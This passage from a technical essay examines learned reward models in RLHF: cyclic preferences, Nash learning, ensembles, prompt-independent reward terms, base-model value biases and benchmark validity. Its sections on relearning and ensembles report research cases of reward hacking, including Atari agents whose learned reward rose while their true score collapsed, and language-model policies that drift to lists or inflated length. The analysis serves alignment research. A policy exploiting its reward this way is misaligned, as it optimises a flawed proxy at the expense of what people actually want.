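Swapping the responses reverses the sign, as it should. Setting b to 1 for every response gives a − a′, which is Bradley–Terry with a as the reward. The model can represent the cycle in prompt G by placing the three responses at equal distances around a circle of radius 0.89. Each then beats the next with log-odds of 0.69, which gives the required probability of two thirds. With enough dimensions, the model can represent any pattern of pairwise probabilities.

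On artificially cyclic data, this model was almost perfectly accurate, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. It also outperformed the Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. But RewardBench evaluates one pair at a time, so a model that gives each response a single score could in principle also get every pair right. The gain on RewardBench may therefore come from greater flexibility in training rather than the ability to represent cycles.

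With unlimited data, a general model identifies the choice probability for every compared pair, regardless of how often each pair appears. Its vectors are not uniquely determined, because rotating all of them by the same angle leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Without further restrictions, the model can't infer one comparison from others, so it needs labels on every pair, whereas Bradley–Terry needs only a chain of comparisons connecting the items. It also still learns from pooled labels, so it can't distinguish two equal groups with firm, opposite preferences from general indifference.

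Without a score, there may be no best response, so we need another rule for choosing a policy. Maximising the win rate against a fixed policy uses the average win rate again, which depends on the opponents. *Nash learning from human feedback* instead looks for the policy with the best win rate against its strongest opponent. For prompt G, this policy gives each response a probability of one third. Any single response would lose to one of the others two thirds of the time, but this mixture ties with every policy. If one response beats each of the others by majority, as H2 does, the method always chooses it.

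This rule also limits how badly a policy can serve people on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) considers people whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and who choose with probability σ(η · difference), where a larger η means less noise. It divides the best achievable average reward by the average reward a method achieves, in the worst case over all populations that fit the labels. For large η, Nash learning keeps this ratio to about η/2, and no method that uses one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee a lower ratio. Choosing the response with the highest Bradley–Terry reward gives a worst-case ratio of at least about η, and the ratio has no upper limit if the two responses in each pair are not independent draws from one distribution.

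## Experiments on reusing and retraining with learned rewards

Two reward models that learned from the same comparisons can score a response at 3 and at 8 without disagreeing about anything, because the labels leave the prompt offset free. It is a different matter if one model ranks B1 above B2 and the other ranks B2 above B1. Neither an offset nor a difference in scale can reverse the order of two responses to the same prompt:

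| What differs between two reward models | Can an offset explain it? | Can scale explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Score of one response | Yes | Yes |
| Gap between two responses to a prompt | No | Yes |
| Order of two responses to a prompt | No | No |

A reversed order therefore has another cause. The labels may not cover those responses, or there may be too few labels to determine which response is better. Training may also have stopped early or followed the network's inductive bias. The cause matters because more labels of the same kind would fix a shortage but not a gap in coverage.

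The test is easiest to interpret when both models learn from the same dataset, or when a known reward generates the labels. Otherwise the models may differ because their labellers disagreed, or because their datasets contained different mixes of pairs. In tasks with many steps, potential shaping takes the place of the offset. It leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so it can't explain why an agent trained on a learned reward behaves badly in the original environment.

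Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, come close to applying this test. They trained a small language model with one reward output, froze everything below that output, attached nine more outputs and trained all ten on the same pairs. On each of four benchmark sets, the variance of the ten scores for a preferred response averaged more than 4. The gap between the preferred and the rejected response also varied a lot, so the outputs differ by more than an offset. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the outputs learned different preferences, but a difference in scale would also make the gaps vary. Ruling that out would require counting how often two outputs disagree about which response is better.

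The design suggests that the ten outputs disagree because of how they were trained. Each output is a weighted sum of the same 2,048 frozen features, so fitting it is ordinary logistic regression, and ten fits to enough varied pairs should reach the same weights. These fits ran for 2,060 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001. The optimiser moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, so no weight can have moved much more than 0.02. Random starting weights are typically about that large, so a good part of each random start probably remained. Training the outputs for much longer would show whether the disagreement shrinks.

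### Training a new agent on a frozen reward

A more demanding test of a learned reward is relearning: freezing the reward and training a new policy on it from scratch. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tried this on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agents learned from expert demonstrations and from comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program labelled the clips according to the game's true score. The agent and the reward model trained together, so the labelled data kept growing with clips of the agent's latest play.

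Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the best run on each game, froze it and used it to train a new agent. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained while their reward model was still being learned. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where its predicted reward rose while its true score collapsed.

The details of the experiment rule out several explanations for the failure. The new agent was clearly good at raising the learned reward, so the problem was the reward, not the reinforcement learning. Comparing clips of equal length leaves a constant reward per step undetermined, but such a constant is harmless in a task that never ends, and Ibarz and colleagues hid the ends of games from the agent. A shortage of labels doesn't explain the failure either, because the frozen reward had been trained on the full schedule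 of 6,800 labels, as many as the successful agents had received over their whole training.

The labels covered only the first agent's play, and the new agent found loopholes outside it. When agent and reward train together, by contrast, exploitative play soon appears in the clips and is labelled as bad, which closes the loophole. This is good evidence that the new agent's exploits come from missing label coverage. One could confirm this by comparing the effect of adding a few hundred labels on the new agent's play with the effect of adding the same number on the first agent's play.

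McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) focused on relearning in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. In one task, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. They varied how long the data-gathering policy trained in total, up to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. Longer training raised the data-gathering policy's own return but lowered the return of the relearned policies. Choosing a reward by the data-gathering policy's performance would therefore have selected the worst one for relearning.

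McKinney and colleagues suspect that the data's coverage is the cause here too. In an example dataset from the 8-million-step setting, nearly all the clips showed the robot running well, while one from the 1-million-step setting covered the whole range from bad to good. A new policy moves badly at first, so it needs a reward that can distinguish very bad movements from slightly better ones.

Coverage is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Two clips of good running differ little in true reward, so each label also carries less information about large differences, which is a problem of finite data. To test this, one could keep the 8-million-step dataset and add a fixed number of labels, either on more clips of the same kind or on clips from half-trained policies. If only the clips from half-trained policies helped, coverage would be the better explanation.

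The network's flexibility probably contributed as well. McKinney and colleagues mention that HalfCheetah's true reward is essentially linear in the reward model's inputs. A linear model fitted to clips of fast running could therefore have extrapolated to slow running, provided that the clips varied in every relevant feature. Fitting a linear model to the same labels would be an easy way to test this. Longer training of the first policy made no significant difference in their small grid worlds, so the effect isn't universal.

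### What averaging several rewards can fix

The clearest case of missing coverage is one of those grid worlds, which has two rooms joined by a doorway and rewards the agent for staying in the inside room. The policy that gathered the data rarely visited the other room, so the labels barely constrained the reward there. McKinney and colleagues then computed the near-optimal policy for each learned reward directly, so there is no question of whether the new agent trained for long enough.

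With a single reward network, some of the new policies did substantially better than the policy that gathered the data, but almost as many did substantially worse, with true returns near zero. In the failures, the network had given some unvisited state a higher reward than any visited state, and the new policy went there. With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its data-gathering policy. The ensemble hardly changed how the data-gathering policies performed, so its benefit was visible only after relearning.

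This network reads each state as a separate input, so it has little basis for guessing the reward of a state it never saw. Its output there is close to random, and averaging shrinks random errors. Suppose the inside room has a reward of 2 and there are 40 unseen states outside, whose learned rewards vary randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that at least one of them beats the inside room depends on how far the five networks share their errors:

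| Reward | Standard deviation of errors | Chance that an unseen state beats the inside room |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 60% |
| Five networks, errors correlated at 0.9 | 0.96 | 53% |
| Five networks, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.77 | 18% |
| Five networks, independent errors | 0.45 | 0.02% |

An ensemble works very well if its members make different mistakes and hardly at all if they make the same ones. For language models, whether the members make the same mistakes depends on what they have in common.

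### Same labels, different seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how similar reward models are when they are trained on the same preference data. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies of each size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. The team then fine-tuned each copy five times on each task's preference data, using a different seed each time, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

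The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out pairs. At the largest size, it averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2% on helpfulness, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points. But when two models from different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size.

The figure sounds worse than it is, because the top few of 16 responses are often nearly equal in quality and a tiny error can change the winner. The scores that other models give the winner are more informative. Models from the same pretraining seed as the one that chose it scored it fairly high, while models from other seeds scored it significantly lower. A model tends to overrate the responses it picks because it picks partly on its own errors, and models with the same pretraining share some of those errors.

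Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy on one of the rewards, sampled five summaries per post from it every 2,000 steps, and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell during training, and it fell most when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models came from different pretraining seeds.

Since the reward models stayed fixed and only the responses changed, this favours the coverage explanation, in which the policy had moved to text unlike anything in the labelled pairs. Alternatively, training may have made the policy's responses more alike, and smaller true gaps between responses lead to more reversals even if the models' errors stay the same size. Comparing early and late responses with similar gaps, as judged by people, would distinguish the two explanations.

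*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses its reward model's internal representation to measure how far responses lie from those of the starting policy. Responses that GPT-4 flagged as exploiting the reward were much farther away than the trained policy's normal responses. This fits the coverage account, although distance from the starting policy's responses is only a stand-in for distance from the labelled ones.

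Ensembles also worked better when their members had different pretraining seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five models with different pretraining seeds to ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning. At the largest model size, best-of-n summaries beat the original policy's summaries 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the average of a fine-tuning ensemble and 90% with the average of a pretraining ensemble. This order is consistent with models making more correlated errors when they share pretraining.

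The judge for those figures was a larger reward model trained on the same labels, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a general-purpose language model as the judge instead, ensembles still did better than single models, but more of the trained policies turned out to be exploiting their reward.

Some errors remained even with the pretraining ensembles. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the ensemble-trained policy's answers were lists. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data, so the labels did not favor lists overall. When policies were trained for summary quality, their summaries doubled in length and copied more from the post. When they were trained for factual accuracy, using labels on single responses rather than pairs, their summaries became shorter and left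 out numbers.

The ensemble members all made these mistakes, so checking for disagreement among them did not reveal the problem. They may extrapolate in the same way because they share an architecture and were pretrained on a similar mix of text, or they may all exaggerate a weak pattern in the shared labels. If an ensemble retrained on a different sample of labels from the same source also favoured lists, chance patterns in one dataset would not be the reason. Labelling pairs that differ only in format would then show which format people prefer.

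Banerjee and colleagues also use the disagreement between their ten outputs to penalise a policy more heavily for changing its behaviour where the scores vary. They trained 80 policies with this penalty and 80 with an ordinary one, then judged them with a larger reward model. Only 5% of the policies trained with the new penalty ended up worse than the starting policy, compared with 29% of the others, although the average reward was about the same. But the variance of raw scores includes differences in prompt offset, which don't matter for training a policy. The penalty may therefore restrict changes to the policy even on prompts where all ten outputs rank the responses identically. Subtracting each output's average score for the prompt before computing the variance would remove these offsets.

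### Rewards that barely use the prompt

A reward model can also fit its labels while depending little on the prompt. Suppose the only labelled pair about capitals asks for the capital of France, and the labellers prefer "Paris" to "Rome". A reward that scores "Paris" 2 higher than "Rome" for every prompt fits this label perfectly, but it also prefers "Paris" as the capital of Italy. Unlike a prompt offset, a term that depends only on the response can easily make the wrong response win.

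Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, found the pattern in QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model that does well on standard benchmarks. They took response pairs from two of its training datasets, replaced each prompt with other prompts chosen at random from the same data, and scored the responses again. The reward gaps stayed centred on their original values.

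Preference data allow this because a given pair of responses almost always appears with a single prompt, so no comparison tests how the gap changes with the prompt. However, the swap test exaggerates the practical danger. Both responses are usually off topic for a random prompt, and it is unclear which of two irrelevant answers should win. The prompts that matter are those for which both responses are plausible.

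Mao and colleagues' method for measuring the prompt-free part accounts for this by giving more weight to prompts that would be likely to produce both responses. It then finds the number d that can be subtracted from the model's reward gap on every prompt to make the weighted average predicted preference 50%. This d is the prompt-free gap. Suppose a model scores "Paris" above "Rome" by 3 when the question is about France and by 1 when it is about Italy, and the two prompts have equal weight. Then d is 2, because σ(3 − 2) + σ(1 − 2) = 1. Subtracting d leaves +1 for France and −1 for Italy, so the prompt-specific part favors the right answer to each question. The model still scores "Paris" higher for Italy because the prompt-free gap is larger than the prompt-specific one.

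They use d to choose training examples. At each step, the model trains only on pairs for which d in favour of the chosen response is small, and pairs with a large d go back into the pool for later. To see whether this helps, they built two datasets with a known flaw from comparisons of Reddit replies:

| Training data | Method | Average score on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response chosen in 80% of pairs | Ordinary training | 50.6 |
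| Longer response chosen in 80% of pairs | Prioritised pairs | 55.8 |
| Original pairs plus reversed copies | Ordinary training | 46.4 |
| Original pairs plus reversed copies | Prioritised pairs | 51.6 |
| Original pairs only | Ordinary training | 52.0 |

The reversed copies are close to a control for coverage. Each copy keeps the two responses, adds to the prompt an instruction to be as long or as short as possible, and swaps the label so that the response that better fits the instruction wins. A reward that ignores the prompt can't fit both a pair and its copy. Ordinary training still produced a reward with a large prompt-free part, which favoured the responses that people had originally rejected. A lack of coverage alone can't explain this, because the data contained the same pairs with different prompts. Training must be partly responsible, because length was an easier pattern to learn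 than the preferences of Reddit users.

The method also helped with ordinary data. With 300,000 pairs and an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 72% to 82%. When models trained on the Reddit comparisons were used to pick the best of 32 responses, the length-adjusted win rate on a standard chat benchmark rose from 35.8% to 44.7%. These gains may not all come from attending to the prompt. Pairs with a small prompt-free gap are often ones the model still gets wrong, and concentrating on hard examples can help for other reasons. Prioritising pairs by their total reward gap instead would show how much of the improvement is specific to the prompt-free part.

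### Values that come from the base model

Eisenstein and colleagues changed only the random seed of pretraining, but reward models built on different companies' language models differ in many more ways. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

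One experiment used a word list validated by psychologists to compare words about individual achievement, such as "success", with words about relationships, such as "love". Llama-based models ranked the achievement words higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked the relationship words lower. The order reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. On average, a Gemma-based model's top ten answers included five relationship words and no achievement words, while a Llama-based model's included 3.7 relationship words and 2.3 achievement words.

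All the words answer the same prompt, and the comparison uses only their ranks, so offsets and scale don't affect it. But publicly released models differ in training data and method as well as in base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two models was widest at the start of training, which used about 77,000 pairs. It narrowed as scores for achievement words rose in the Gemma-based model and scores for relationship words rose in the Llama-based model, but it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through.

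They traced the difference back to the language models. Among the instruction-tuned versions that developers had built the reward models on, Llama was relatively more likely to answer "Freedom" and Gemma "Love". This held in all 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma models they compared, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the difference tended to grow with model size. They also tested two small models without instruction tuning. Llama again ranked achievement words higher and Gemma relationship words, so the difference goes back to pretraining.

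The gap between models also depended on the amount of preference data. The Llama- and Gemma-based models still differed clearly after training on 13,000 pairs, and it took roughly 100,000 to bring them close together. Models based on Alibaba's Qwen, which favoured relationship words even more strongly than Gemma did, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama- and Gemma-based models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but that team's training method was designed to preserve the language model's original abilities and may have preserved its values as well.

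This design separates the effect of the base model from the effect of data quantity better than the earlier studies do. The results show that the base model supplies part of the ranking and that labels can gradually override it. Larger datasets also meant more training steps, since every model made two passes over its data. But the second pass over the 77,000 pairs didn't close the gap, so extra steps alone are unlikely to explain the result.

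It is still unclear whether coverage or finite data is the better description. Few people can have labelled one-word answers about the greatest thing ever, so the models must have learned about "love" and "freedom" from longer responses on other subjects. One could test this by labelling a few hundred comparisons between such words and adding them to the smallest dataset. If they had as much effect as tens of thousands of general pairs, the general data had failed to cover the question. The new labels would also show which base model was closer to people's views.

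### Does benchmark accuracy predict a good policy?

Developers pick reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well that works in *RewardBench 2*. In most of their benchmark, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Another part uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It checks whether every right answer scores above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the score differences among the right answers. The prompt offset and the scale don't affect the results of any of these tests.

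Reward models with higher benchmark accuracy generally chose better responses in best-of-16 sampling. Malik and colleagues drew 16 responses per question from the language model Tulu 3 8B and had each of 113 reward models choose among them. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of its choices was 0.87.

The link between benchmark accuracy and policy performance was much weaker for reinforcement learning. The same language model was trained with PPO on each of 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained directly on the preference data with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all led to policies about as good as the DPO version, so extra accuracy made little difference above a fairly low threshold.

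The exceptions were reward models that had started from a different model than the policy. Some had started from Meta's chat version of Llama, while the policy came from the Tulu version of the same pretrained model. These reward models were among the best on the benchmark, yet the policies trained on them often failed to improve. Results also dropped, though less, when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply the recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

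Their experiments don't establish why the match matters. The high correlation for best-of-16 suggests that accurate reward models can generally score the starting policy's responses well, whichever base model they were trained from. Problems would then begin when training moves the policy away from those responses, because rewards from different base models extrapolate differently. This coverage explanation agrees with what Eisenstein and colleagues saw as their policies trained.

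But in this comparison, unlike the others, scale could also explain the shortfall. With a fixed KL penalty, a reward model with small gaps between responses would barely move the policy, however accurate it was. In PPO, even the prompt offset can make a difference. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with the penalty reduced from 0.05 to 0.0325 and found the same shortfall. That reduction would compensate for a scale difference of a factor of about 1.5, but reward models can differ by more.

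One could remove differences in scale and offset by rescaling every reward to have the same spread on the starting policy's responses and subtracting each prompt's average. If the mismatched reward models still did worse, one could train both kinds on new labels for responses that the policy produces during PPO. If the difference then disappeared, the original labels had not covered those responses well enough. If it persisted, the base model would be shaping the reward even where people had labelled the responses.
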